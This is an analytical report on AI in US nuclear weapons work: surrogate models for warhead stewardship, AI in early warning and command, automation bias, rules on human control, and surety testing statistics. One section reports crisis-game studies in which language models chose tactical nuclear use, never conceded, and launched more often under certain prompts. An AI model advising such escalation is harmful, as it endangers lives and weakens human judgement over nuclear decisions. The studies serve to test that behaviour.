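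A bias in a surrogate also matters because every warhead approved on the strength of that surrogate would share the error. The committee illustrated the effect of shared errors with two imaginary types of weapon, each with a 90 per cent chance of working. Units of the first type vary and nine in ten work, so using two raises the chance of at least one success to 99 per cent. Units of the second type hardly vary, but scientists are unsure about the physics of their materials. There is a 90 per cent chance that all of them work and a 10 per cent chance that none do, so using two is no more likely to succeed than using one.

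The laboratories had no exact figure for the reliability of the nuclear explosive package before AI arrived either. Raboin writes that there has never been enough test data to measure it, even when testing was legal. In reports to the Pentagon, the laboratories assert that it is 1.0. They do measure the reliability of the electrical parts, which they can test in quantity. For the nuclear package, *M/U* is more informative than the asserted 1.0, but it describes whether the weapon works when intended and can't establish that it almost never detonates by accident.

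The W88, a submarine-launched warhead, was designed to be powerful for its weight, which left its first stage with a small margin. Los Alamos applied QMU to the W88 and made two design changes that it expected to widen the margin, according to the National Academies. Widening the margin is the most dependable response to an uncertainty that nobody can measure well, because it protects against errors that analysts have missed as well as those they have counted. In its AI strategy, however, NNSA hopes that AI will help to "reduce design margins in environmental specifications" before experimental data is available. These margins are allowances for conditions such as heat and vibration. Some may well be excessive, but cutting them on the basis of a model's predictions removes the protection against that model's errors.

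The ratio is most useful for following one weapon over time. For example, designers can calculate it as the gas in a warhead's gas bottle ages and replace the bottle before the ratio gets too low. If a laboratory switched from a physics code to a surrogate partway through, a jump in the ratio might come from the new tool rather than the weapon. Running the code and the surrogate together for several years would let the laboratory tell which had caused the jump.

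### A forecast of fusion ignition

The best public test of these methods comes from the National Ignition Facility. On 5 December 2022, a fuel capsule there released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy after the lasers had delivered 2.05 megajoules, the first time a laser fusion experiment had passed break-even. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition* reports that a Livermore team had shown the laboratory's leaders a forecast a few days earlier, with a 50.2 per cent chance of this result. For the previous design, which set a record in August 2021, the chance estimated with the team's model was 17.3 per cent.

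Kustowski and colleagues explain how the team did it. Two shots of the same design can give very different results, because capsules have small defects and the lasers don't always deliver their energy as planned. For the record shot and several repeats, the team worked backwards from the measurements to the flaws that could have caused them, such as lopsided compression or stray material mixing into the fuel. The team used Bayesian inference, which tries many combinations of flaws and weights each by how well it fits the measurements. This takes about a million evaluations, far too many for the physics code, so the team used a surrogate. This gave them a statistical description of what tends to go wrong at the facility.

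The new design used more laser energy and a thicker capsule, so the old surrogate no longer applied directly. With as little as two weeks before a shot, the team couldn't run another 30,000 simulations. It ran a few dozen at carefully chosen points and used them to adjust the existing surrogate, a technique called transfer learning. It then fed the known pattern of flaws through the adjusted surrogate to predict how often the energy released would exceed the energy delivered.

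The actual yield fell towards the upper end of the range to which the model had given a 50 per cent probability. Kustowski and colleagues report that later shots with the same laser energy also matched the predictions.

The team published the work in *Science* in 2025 with a higher probability for the same shot, 74 per cent. Kelli Humbird, one of the team's leaders, told Gizmodo in *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* that later changes to the model's physics had raised the figure from 50 to 70 per cent. A single shot can't show that the model became more accurate, though Gizmodo describes the change that way. A success is only about one and a half times as likely under a 74 per cent forecast as under a 50 per cent one, and the changes came after the shot. Humbird had warned in Livermore's account that "one good prediction doesn't validate a model". The team's 2023 slides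 give 48 per cent for the new design and 7 per cent for the older one, so the estimate for the older design seems to depend a good deal on modelling choices.

Still, this was a real forecast with a stated probability, which most uses of AI in weapons work have not produced in public. It shows that a surrogate corrected with experimental data can give a useful estimate for a design slightly different from those already tested. In this case, the laser energy was about 8 per cent higher. Human designers had chosen the new design using conventional simulations, and the learned model only estimated how it would perform.

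The nearest equivalent for weapons is a tested warhead with an ageing or slightly altered part, where old nuclear tests could serve as the 2021 shots did. A new warhead would be a much larger step. The fusion facility can also make a couple of dozen ignition attempts a year, so over time the team can check whether shots given a 50 per cent chance of success succeed about half the time. Warhead designers can't make that check for full explosions.

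### The case for confidence without testing

Supporters of AI in stewardship can make a reasonable argument that it will extend confidence in the arsenal without nuclear tests:

1. The physics codes, adjusted to past tests, already predict warhead behaviour well enough for the annual assessment.
2. A surrogate closely reproduces a code's output in a small fraction of the time.
3. Scientists can therefore examine far more combinations of ageing, manufacturing variation and uncertain physics.
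4. Examining more combinations reveals weaknesses earlier and gives a better estimate of *U*.

The laboratories could then remain confident in old warheads for longer, and perhaps become confident in new ones, without exploding any.

The argument that surrogates let engineers examine more combinations of inputs is strong. In 2009 the National Academies' committee found that the laboratories lacked the computing power to sample uncertain inputs in high detail, and that sampling so many inputs at once was an unsolved problem. Surrogates directly help with the shortage of computing power. The claim that they are accurate also holds, as long as engineers stay within the range they sampled.

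The argument depends mainly on the codes being good enough to begin with, and a surrogate adds no evidence that they are. If a code leaves out a physical process, its surrogate will too, however many times it is run. The committee had already noticed an unstated assumption at the laboratories that "imperfect code is somehow good at calculating sensitivities", meaning how much the output changes when an input does. Surrogates can repeat that calculation on a huge scale with little computing time. Analysts could end up with a more precise value of *U*, perhaps a smaller one, that was no closer to the truth.

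Scientists can improve a surrogate after training it on simulations. *Deep learning for physics*, by the Livermore physicist Spears, describes training a model on simulations first, with constraints that force its output to obey physical principles, and then improving it with experimental data. The ignition forecast combined simulation and experiment in a similar way. Experiments are also still producing new data. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) reports using the intense neutrons from an ignition shot to test whether samples of weapons-grade plutonium would survive hostile conditions in a nuclear conflict. Larger fusion yields also give scientists more chances to refine the models that predict weapon performance, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2025).

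This is a good reply within the range the experiments cover. A learned model can correct a mismatch before anyone knows which equation caused it. But the committee warned that scientists may attribute a mismatch to the wrong kind of error, for example by changing the physics to make up for a mesh that was too coarse. A learned correction can hide the same mistake. It fits the existing experiments but may fail on the next problem, because nobody has established why it worked.

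No permitted experiment reproduces some steps, such as the first stage igniting the second, so any correction for them has to come from the old nuclear tests. The American archive covers about a thousand tests, too few to train a large model on their own. Ahrens and colleagues estimate that models of sufficient quality typically need tens of thousands to millions of training samples. Simulated data has to fill the gap, and it contains the simulator's errors.

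The argument therefore works best for familiar warheads that are slowly ageing, and is weaker for the new weapons that NNSA also wants to build quickly. A cautious laboratory could still use surrogates to search for new designs, run the full physics code on the few it wanted to pursue, and stay close to tested designs.

NNSA's strategy says that trustworthy AI is still a developing field, and that high-consequence decisions will need more conservative methods until the laboratories resolve questions such as bias and explainability. The laboratories can either restrict AI to validated solutions or keep a person in the process. The second method works only if that person can recognise a wrong answer.

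### The loss of designers' judgement

Raboin describes experience that the original designers had and their successors lack. They developed weapons from the beginning and saw them go into full production. When a test failed, they learned what had gone wrong and widened the margin. They rarely measured exactly where a design would stop working, but they knew which features mattered. A designer who was 30 at the last American test in 1992 would now be 64.

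QMU was partly a way to replace this experience. To calculate a margin, a young engineer has to work out what the original designer intended, search old production records and think through how a part could fail. Raboin saw the exercise as training for the next generation as well as a method of assessment. The National Academies' committee concluded that QMU can't become a "black box" of formulas because experts have to judge the uncertainties. It warned that the number of such experts would fall without continued projects and experiments.

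AI could now take over much of that exercise. In its strategy, NNSA planned to adapt general-purpose models with classified data to make a "knowledge assistant" for weapon designers, particularly to help new recruits understand earlier work. This is useful when much of the knowledge is in old reports whose writers have retired. But a recruit who reads a summary of why a part has its shape probably learns less than one who had to work out the reason, and may not notice if the summary is wrong. NNSA's seven current warhead programmes help counter this by giving young designers real weapons to work on.

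The size of the effect is unknown, but the laboratories could measure it. Before each fusion shot or hydrodynamic test, designers could write down their own prediction without seeing the model's, and the laboratory could record how accurate each prediction was. If the designers' predictions became less accurate over the years as they used AI more, managers would have early evidence of a problem.

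NNSA's leaders have made statements that are hard to reconcile. Williams wrote that AI can "support, but never replace" human expertise and accountability, but in the same article he praised AI and 3D printing for getting round "sparse engineering talent". He made a comparison with the Tallboy, a British Second World War bomb that depended on the genius of one engineer, Barnes Wallis. Doing without such an engineer is riskier for a warhead than for a test vehicle, because experts have to judge what tests can't establish about a warhead.

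The agency's chief information officer, James Wolff, said more bluntly in 2026 that AI would probably let NNSA reduce "the number of people that are supporting the mission" and that he would "absolutely do that", according to FedScoop's *Nuclear agency's top IT official says AI gains will lead to workforce cuts*. He expects AI to reduce staffing as well as save time, but he runs information technology, so his remarks aren't evidence of a plan to cut weapon designers.

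NNSA has about 1,800 federal staff, who oversee more than 55,000 contractor employees, according to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2024). Weapon designers are among the contractor employees, because companies and other organisations run the laboratories for the government.

NNSA has struggled to hire enough of these overseers. A 2020 internal study found that it needed 684 more federal employees by fiscal 2026, an increase of 41 per cent (Government Executive, 2024). GAO found that the agency's planned budget requests covered about 200 fewer positions than the study called for. Officials in NNSA's nonproliferation office said that heavy workloads made it hard to keep scientists and other technical staff. Without enough of these people, the agency will find it harder to question a laboratory's surrogate model or notice that nobody has validated it.

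There is less information about the contractors. GAO reported in July 2026 that NNSA had gathered preliminary figures on the workforce its science facilities would need over 20 years but had not turned them into a full assessment and had no plans to. According to Edwards (2026), in *GAO Urges NNSA to Assess Workforce Needs, Update ST&E Facility Investment Plans*, NNSA blamed a deadline for supplying facility data to another planning exercise. GAO had also recommended in 2025 that NNSA work out how its internal reforms would affect its present and future workforce. FedScoop reported in 2026 that this recommendation was still open. Until NNSA does this work, it can't say which jobs AI could safely take over and which jobs people must keep doing to learn how to check the models.

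## AI in early warning, planning and command

Officers rely on the missile warning systems within nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). If a warning is false, they may have only minutes to find the error, whereas scientists may have years to find one in a surrogate model of a warhead.

### How NC3 works and where AI fits

In a missile attack, infrared satellites would detect the heat of the exhaust within about a minute of launch. Ground radars would pick up the missiles later, once they rose above the horizon. Officers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado would compare the satellite and radar data and say how confident they were that the attack was real. The President would then confer with military commanders and choose among responses that planners had prepared. An encoded order would go out by satellite, radio aircraft and land line to the crews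 of missiles, submarines and bombers, who would check that it was genuine before acting.

A missile fired from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast could take half that or less. Once officers have assessed the warning, the President might have ten minutes or less to decide.

Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military AI, told War on the Rocks in 2026 that nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI. They said work continues on AI for the cyber security of nuclear command, control and communications, but that the Pentagon is concentrating on conventional planning, intelligence analysis and office work. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI could help commanders make decisions faster but must never make nuclear decisions for them.

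| Function | What AI could do | Public status |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor processing | Separate missile launches from fires, sunlight and other heat sources | Simpler forms in use |
| Cyber defence | Spot intruders on NC3 networks | Under way |
| Planning | Match weapons to targets and compare options | In use for conventional war; no confirmed nuclear use |
| Message routing | Find a working path for an order when links fail | Discussed |
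| Advice to leaders | Summarise a crisis, predict the enemy's response, recommend an action | Discussed; no confirmed nuclear use |

These uses differ greatly in how much harm an error could do. If cyber-defence software flags a harmless login, an analyst loses an hour. If a sensor classifier mistakes a fire for a launch, the mistake could lead to a conference with the President. A planning error may be harder to notice, because a plan can rest on a wrong assumption for years before anyone needs to use it. A general-purpose model advising a leader may also confabulate, and the leader may have no time to check its claims.

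### Deciding, approving and watching

Almost everyone agrees that people should control nuclear weapons, but "human control" can describe very different jobs. An official could truthfully say that a system for assessing possible launches had a human in it whichever of three jobs the officer did. The officer might study the satellite image and radar track and form a judgement. They might see only "attack, 97 per cent" and press a button to accept or reject it. Or they might watch the software send its warning onwards, with a few seconds to stop it.

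In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to start or end nuclear use, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2026). The word "informing" extends the promise from the launch order to the warning behind it. The promise does not specify whether the human must form a judgement or may simply approve the software's. SIPRI notes elsewhere that each nuclear-armed country has its own understanding of human control.

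An officer's job can also change while its written description stays the same. An officer who has accepted 1,000 correct AI assessments in a row may stop looking at the images, and would then only be monitoring the system. Commanders could test for this by inserting wrong assessments during drills and counting how many the officer rejects.

### What an alarm means

Even an excellent warning system can produce alarms that are usually false, because real attacks are so rare. Let *d* be the chance that the system detects a real attack, *f* the chance of a false alarm on any day, and *p* the chance of an attack on any day. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives:

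*P*(attack | alarm) = *dp* / [*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)]

Suppose the system detects 99.9 per cent of attacks and gives one false alarm in 100,000 days, or about one every 274 years. Suppose also that the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million. Over a million days, we would expect ten false alarms and one attack, which the system would almost certainly detect. So about one alarm in eleven would be caused by a real attack.

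| Case | Chance that an alarm means an attack |
|---|---|
| Figures above | 9% |
| Perfect detection | 9% |
| False alarms ten times rarer | 50% |
| Original system, in a crisis where the daily chance of attack is one in 10,000 | 91% |

Better detection reduces the chance of missing an attack but makes almost no difference to the probability that an alarm is real. Making false alarms rarer raises that probability a great deal. An AI developer who reports only that a classifier catches 99.9 per cent of launches has left out the false-alarm rate, which is more important.

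The crisis figure shows why the advice leaders receive matters as well as the sensors. Given the same system and the same alarm, leaders who thought an attack was a hundred times more likely before the alarm should be ten times as confident that it is real. If an AI model's summary of the crisis exaggerates the enemy's hostility, it will make a false alarm more convincing.

Nobody can measure the daily chance of an attack, and testers would struggle to confirm a system's false-alarm rate. To be 95 per cent confident that it gives fewer than one false alarm in 100,000 days, they would need about 300,000 days, or more than 800 years, without a false alarm. They can run a new classifier on old sensor recordings, but 50 years of recordings without a false alarm would show, with the same confidence, only that the rate is below about one in 6,000 days. At that rate, if the daily chance of an attack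 were one in a million, about 0.6 per cent of alarms would be real.

### Confirmations that share a source

The United States deals with this problem by seeking confirmation from two types of sensor based on different physical principles, usually infrared satellites and radar. If each gives a false alarm once in 100,000 days and their errors are independent, both will give a false alarm on the same day once in ten billion days. Given the earlier chance of attack, when both sensors raise an alarm, there would be a real attack about 99.99 per cent of the time.

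That confidence depends on the errors being independent. Suppose one in ten of the satellite system's false alarms is matched by one in the radar system, because the two share some software. Double false alarms would then occur once in a million days, as often as real attacks, so a double alarm would mean an attack only half the time. Each system would still look as reliable as before when tested alone.

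This kind of failure has happened without AI. On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise got into NORAD's live warning computers, and screens at several command centres showed a large Soviet attack. Because the centres were all displaying the same computer's output, they seemed to confirm one another. Officers discovered the mistake by contacting the satellite and radar sites, which had detected no missiles.

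AI could create shared errors that are harder to trace than a misplaced exercise tape. If developers trained the satellite and radar classifiers on the same simulated attack, both would learn its mistakes. A single model might also combine satellite and radar data before any officer sees them separately. Or a language model might summarise one report for one adviser, then summarise a second report, based on the first, for another adviser. The President would hear the two advisers agree without knowing that they had relied on the same source.

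The remedy used in 1979, checking each sensor's original data, still works if designers preserve it. Officers need access to that data that bypasses the shared software, and enough practice to interpret it.

### Automation bias and the Minab strike

People often accept a machine's output without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave volunteers a simulated flight task with gauges that were always correct. Some also had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid missed an event, volunteers who had it responded to the event 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those working without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, volunteers followed it about two-thirds of the time.

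In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a task closer to military work, asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew the most. The participants were members of the public, so trained officers might behave differently. But the result suggests a short briefing on AI could make senior officials trust it more without making them better at catching its errors.

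Neither experiment could reproduce the fear and time pressure of a nuclear crisis. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* argues that leaders under stress are vulnerable to automation bias, and that AI output often sounds confident when it is wrong. This is plausible, but a frightened leader might instead distrust the AI's output.

The role of AI is disputed in an American strike on a school in the town of Minab, which killed about 120 children during the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. The US military was using Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the company Palantir, which helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), press reports citing US officials attribute the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and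 over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

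These accounts could all be true. If an old database listed the school as a military building, even a flawless model would have passed the error on, and a person could still have approved the target. A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds, but many people can share that work, so we can't infer from that rate how long anyone spent on the school. An investigation would have to establish when someone last checked the site, whether the software recommended it as a target or only displayed it, and what the person who approved it could see.

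### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have begun to test how general-purpose models behave when asked to play or advise a national leader. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 crisis games against one another and against copies of themselves. Each model led one of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War rivals. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once, with options from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

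In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in a limited area. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. After one side made a nuclear threat or carried out a nuclear strike, its opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with deadlines. In open-ended games it was usually restrained and lost every match against the other two models. When the scenario set a time limit, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won three-quarters of them. Payne notes that the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories, so he couldn't fully separate the two effects.

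All-out nuclear war happened three times in the game, once because a model chose it. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a severe action short of all-out war, but the game replaced it with all-out war under a rule that sometimes makes a nuclear action more extreme to represent an accident or a misunderstood order.

The scoring matters as much as the results because it rewarded escalation. In each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. A side that made a concession therefore lost territory and got nothing in return, such as a ceasefire or a grateful ally. Payne answers a related objection, that the Cold War setting steered the models, by pointing out that they behaved very differently from one another despite identical briefings. This shows that the models matter, but they all played under the same scoring. Payne has published the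 code, so someone could change the scoring and see whether the models start to compromise.

A larger study found much less nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models 151 scenarios written by international relations experts, with real countries in the leading role. They varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent.

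Part of the difference from Payne's 95 per cent arises because he counted games instead of answers. His games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions by the two sides. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, 47 per cent of games would include it. The scoring rules, the accidents and the hostile opponents could explain some of the rest.

For anyone buying an advisory system, the benchmark's most useful finding may be that models often changed their answers when asked the same question again. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. But the most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also recommended nuclear use most often. Models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10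 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine.

The language a model reasons in can change its advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a game against an opponent that couldn't retaliate. When the country was already certain to win, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of English runs but never in Japanese. Telling it to write out all its analysis in English raised the launch rate to 93 per cent. With the same English prompt and an instruction to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37 per cent. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language.

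Touchent presented the choice as a board game because some models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. Because of this format, and because launching always guaranteed victory, the launch rates are weak evidence of what a model would advise in a real crisis. The jump from 40 to 93 per cent is more worrying, because an engineer might add an instruction to reason in English for practical reasons and not think to repeat the safety tests.

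None of these studies can estimate how likely a leader with an AI adviser would be to start a nuclear war. They had no human players or experts for comparison, and a leader can reject advice. Newer models have also replaced many of those tested. Such games are useful for showing what a system's behaviour depends on, such as a deadline, a country's name or a line in the instructions. As Jensen and colleagues recommend, an organisation should test the complete system it plans to use, because the system's documents, tools and instructions could all change its answers.

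### Whether AI gives leaders more time

Supporters of AI in NC3 argue that faster processing would give a leader longer to think. In a hypothetical attack, missiles will arrive in 25 minutes. Staff need 12 minutes to assess the warning and gather the leader's advisers, and 5 to send out an order, leaving the leader 8 minutes to decide. If AI cuts the first stage from 12 minutes to 8, the leader has 12 minutes, 50% more. Officers could use the extra four minutes to call the radar sites, as they did in 1979.

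Critics say that the same speed would encourage everyone to move faster. The Arms Control Association expects AI-enabled warfare to leave less time for human judgement and fears that commanders will receive computer-generated lists of options that omit creative solutions. If staff know that an assessment takes 8 minutes, they may start to expect an answer in 20 minutes instead of 25. A rival that fears a faster American response may speed up its own.

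Software can process a satellite image sooner, but it can't make a missile rise above a radar's horizon any earlier. Faster processing could bring the President into the conference sooner with only the satellite's evidence, and everyone would spend the extra minutes waiting for the radar. This is still an improvement if the President waits, but it becomes dangerous if an early and confident assessment leads people to think they don't need the radar's evidence.

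Whether AI gives a President more time to decide depends mainly on the procedures around it. The case for AI is strongest if the minutes it saves are reserved for checking the warning and the final decision comes no earlier. The pressure to decide quickly comes largely from land-based missiles, which an attack could destroy in their silos. Submarines at sea would probably survive and could retaliate later, so a President who trusts them can wait for proof that warning software cannot provide.

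### Rules on AI and nuclear launch

Section 1638 of the US National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a President's decision to use nuclear weapons. The section sets no test for whether a system meets that standard.

In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed on the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two months earlier, a summit in Seoul on military AI had affirmed the need for human control where AI is used in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Sixty countries backed the summit's text, including the United States, Britain and France, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on risks from AI. Russia, India and Pakistan have made similar statements,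 according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. That leaves Israel and North Korea as the only nuclear-armed states without one.

The US–China statement didn't explain how human control should work in practice. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* suggests that, at a minimum, leaders must know when AI produced an assessment, be able to challenge it, and have the authority and time to disregard it. A system that gives an officer only a few seconds to stop an automatic warning would not meet these conditions.

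Nuclear-armed states have been reluctant to accept anything more specific. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly passed resolution 80/23 on AI in nuclear command, control and communications by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, the resolution asks states to adopt and publish policies that keep such systems under human control. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* reports that the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. Seven of these nine nuclear-armed states had already endorsed the principle of human control. The Observer Research Foundation thinks the major nuclear powers wanted to avoid future commitments that might limit their strategy.

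Congress is considering firmer rules. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence act for fiscal 2027 that would ban AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The committee left out a wider ban proposed by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Her bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI to select nuclear targets or to carry out a launch or detonation.

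Under the committee's text, software could choose the targets and rank the options as long as a person decided whether to launch. Under Gillibrand's bill, planners would have to choose the targets themselves, although the bill doesn't say whether AI may sort the intelligence they use. Neither ban covers the classifier used to warn of an attack.

Gillibrand's bill would also create a review process that could cover more uses of AI than its ban. For uses that the Pentagon designates as high-consequence, a senior official would have to confirm in writing that the system had been tested realistically and that operators could override it. The bill's definition of these uses mentions NC3, so the review could cover warning software. The drafting needs some work, however, because the bill lists AI for nuclear target selection among the uses that need approval, then bans it outright.

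| Rule | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1638 | AI must not compromise nuclear safeguards | Law, as a statement of policy |
| US–China statement | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Political commitment |
| UN resolution 80/23 | Published national policies on human control of NC3 | Passed, but not binding |
| Senate committee's draft | No AI in the decision to launch or detonate | Not yet law |
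| Gillibrand's bill | No AI in choosing nuclear targets or carrying out a launch | Referred to committee in June |

The committee's ban has become part of a wider dispute over the defence budget and Iran. The House passed its own version of the act on 22 July, but the Senate had failed to open debate a week earlier, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The final act's future was still uncertain in mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget* shows that members of Congress were still arguing over other provisions in early December. If they don't finish before the new Congress meets in January, both the draft act and Gillibrand's bill will lapse, and their supporters will have to reintroduce them.

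## Nuclear safety standards and the testing of AI components

A ban on AI in launch decisions would leave many other uses legal, and someone would still have to show that each AI component was safe enough for its job. The United States already has a very demanding standard for the weapons themselves. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the official handbook on US nuclear weapons, a weapon must always detonate on its intended target when the President authorises it, and never in any other circumstances.

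The demands for reliability and safety in a nuclear weapon conflict. An extra lock makes an accidental detonation less likely, but it could also jam when a crew receives a genuine order. Engineers therefore treat the two as separate properties. Reliability is the probability that a weapon performs as designed in the conditions expected in service. Safety depends on how the weapon fails, and it has to hold in a plane crash or a fire, after which nobody expects the weapon to work. An AI component could compromise reliability by losing a genuine launch order it was meant to route, or safety by closing a switch at the wrong time.

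### The limits on accidental detonation

The Pentagon has four nuclear surety standards, which it sets out in the Department of Defense's *DoDM 3150.02* (2014). They require "positive measures" to:

1. prevent a weapon from producing a nuclear yield in an accident, or after a crew jettisons it;
2. prevent anyone from deliberately prearming, arming, launching or releasing a weapon, except under emergency war orders or at the direction of "competent authority";
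3. prevent the same actions from happening inadvertently, in normal conditions or in any credible accident;
4. keep the weapons secure.

Prearming is the first, reversible step in readying a weapon. A nuclear yield means an energy release greater than that of four pounds of TNT.

The handbook adds numerical limits, which apply before the weapon receives the signals that enable it. In normal conditions, the chance of a premature detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. In an accident, it must not exceed one in a million. If the conventional explosive goes off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield must also not exceed one in a million. For an arsenal of 4,000 weapons, the first limit allows at most a one-in-250,000 chance that any of them would detonate prematurely in normal conditions during their lifetimes.

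The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapons Systems* (2020) sets further limits for missiles and aircraft. The strictest allows at most a one-in-a-trillion chance that the system inadvertently launches a land-based missile during the missile's lifetime. Designers must also ensure that neither a single component failure nor two independent human errors could authorise, prearm, arm, launch or release a weapon.

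### How many tests a one-in-a-billion claim needs

Suppose a component fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who have seen no failures can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any value of *p* that would make such a clean record less than 5 per cent likely. The highest value they can't rule out satisfies:

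(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The same formula gives the 300,000 days that testers would need to check a warning system's false-alarm rate.

| Event | Limit | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|
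| Premature detonation in normal conditions | One in a billion per weapon lifetime | 3 billion |
| Detonation in an accident | One in a million per accident | 3 million |
| Accidental ignition of a missile's motors | One in 10 million per missile lifetime | 30 million |
| Inadvertent launch of a land-based missile | One in a trillion per missile lifetime | 3 trillion |
| Missile wrongly confirms that it is on course for an authorised target | One in 1,000 per missile | 3,000 |

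At one trial a second, three billion trials would take 95 years. A computer running 10,000 simulated trials a second would finish them in three and a half days. For software, the main obstacle is the rule's other requirement, that the trials be independent and represent real use. Three billion slight variations on 10,000 sensor recordings contain little more information than the recordings themselves, which can support a limit no lower than three in 10,000.

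Simulated trials also can't reveal failures in situations that the simulator leaves out. Suppose one in a million real situations is of a kind the testers didn't think to include, and the component fails in a tenth of those. Its true failure rate is then at least one in 10 million, a hundred times the limit, but it could pass all three billion tests.

The limit for normal conditions also covers a whole lifetime. A component that makes one decision a second for 30 years makes about 950 million decisions. To keep the lifetime risk to one in a billion, the chance of a dangerous error in each decision would have to be around one in a billion billion.

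### Physical barriers and readable code

Supporting a one-in-a-billion safety claim by direct testing would take about three billion trials without a failure, which nobody has run, so warhead designers divide the claim among several barriers. According to Live Science's *What stops nuclear weapons from accidentally detonating?*, the Department of Energy requires nested sets of largely independent safety devices, and treats two sets as giving one-in-a-million assurance and three as giving one in a billion. That implies a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure for each set, which 3,000 trials without a failure can support.

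Engineers can also give physical reasons why the barriers should work. An enclosure keeps stray electricity away from the parts that set off the explosives. Signals can enter only through stronglinks, switches that respond to one pattern of long and short pulses and lock if they receive any other. If the pattern had 24 pulses, there would be 2²⁴ (nearly 17 million) possibilities, and a random surge would have only one chance to match it. A weapon typically has two stronglinks with different patterns. A person has to enter one pattern, because the weapon can't store it, and sensors supply the other when the weapon follows the expected flight path.

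A hot enough fire will eventually make the enclosure fail. Designers therefore add weaklinks, which are parts the weapon needs to detonate and which fail at a lower temperature or a weaker shock than the stronglinks. Engineers can heat both and confirm that the weaklink fails first.

As with satellite and radar alarms, the failure probabilities can be multiplied only if the barriers fail independently. If one accident in 100,000 could defeat all three sets at once, their combined assurance would be no better than one in 100,000.

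Reviewers can read software's source code as well as test it. The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020) covers programs that handle the signals for targeting, authorising, arming, launching or releasing a nuclear weapon, or for making it safe again. It requires reviewers to examine the source code. All of the code, including any that another program generated, should be "intelligible and easily audited".

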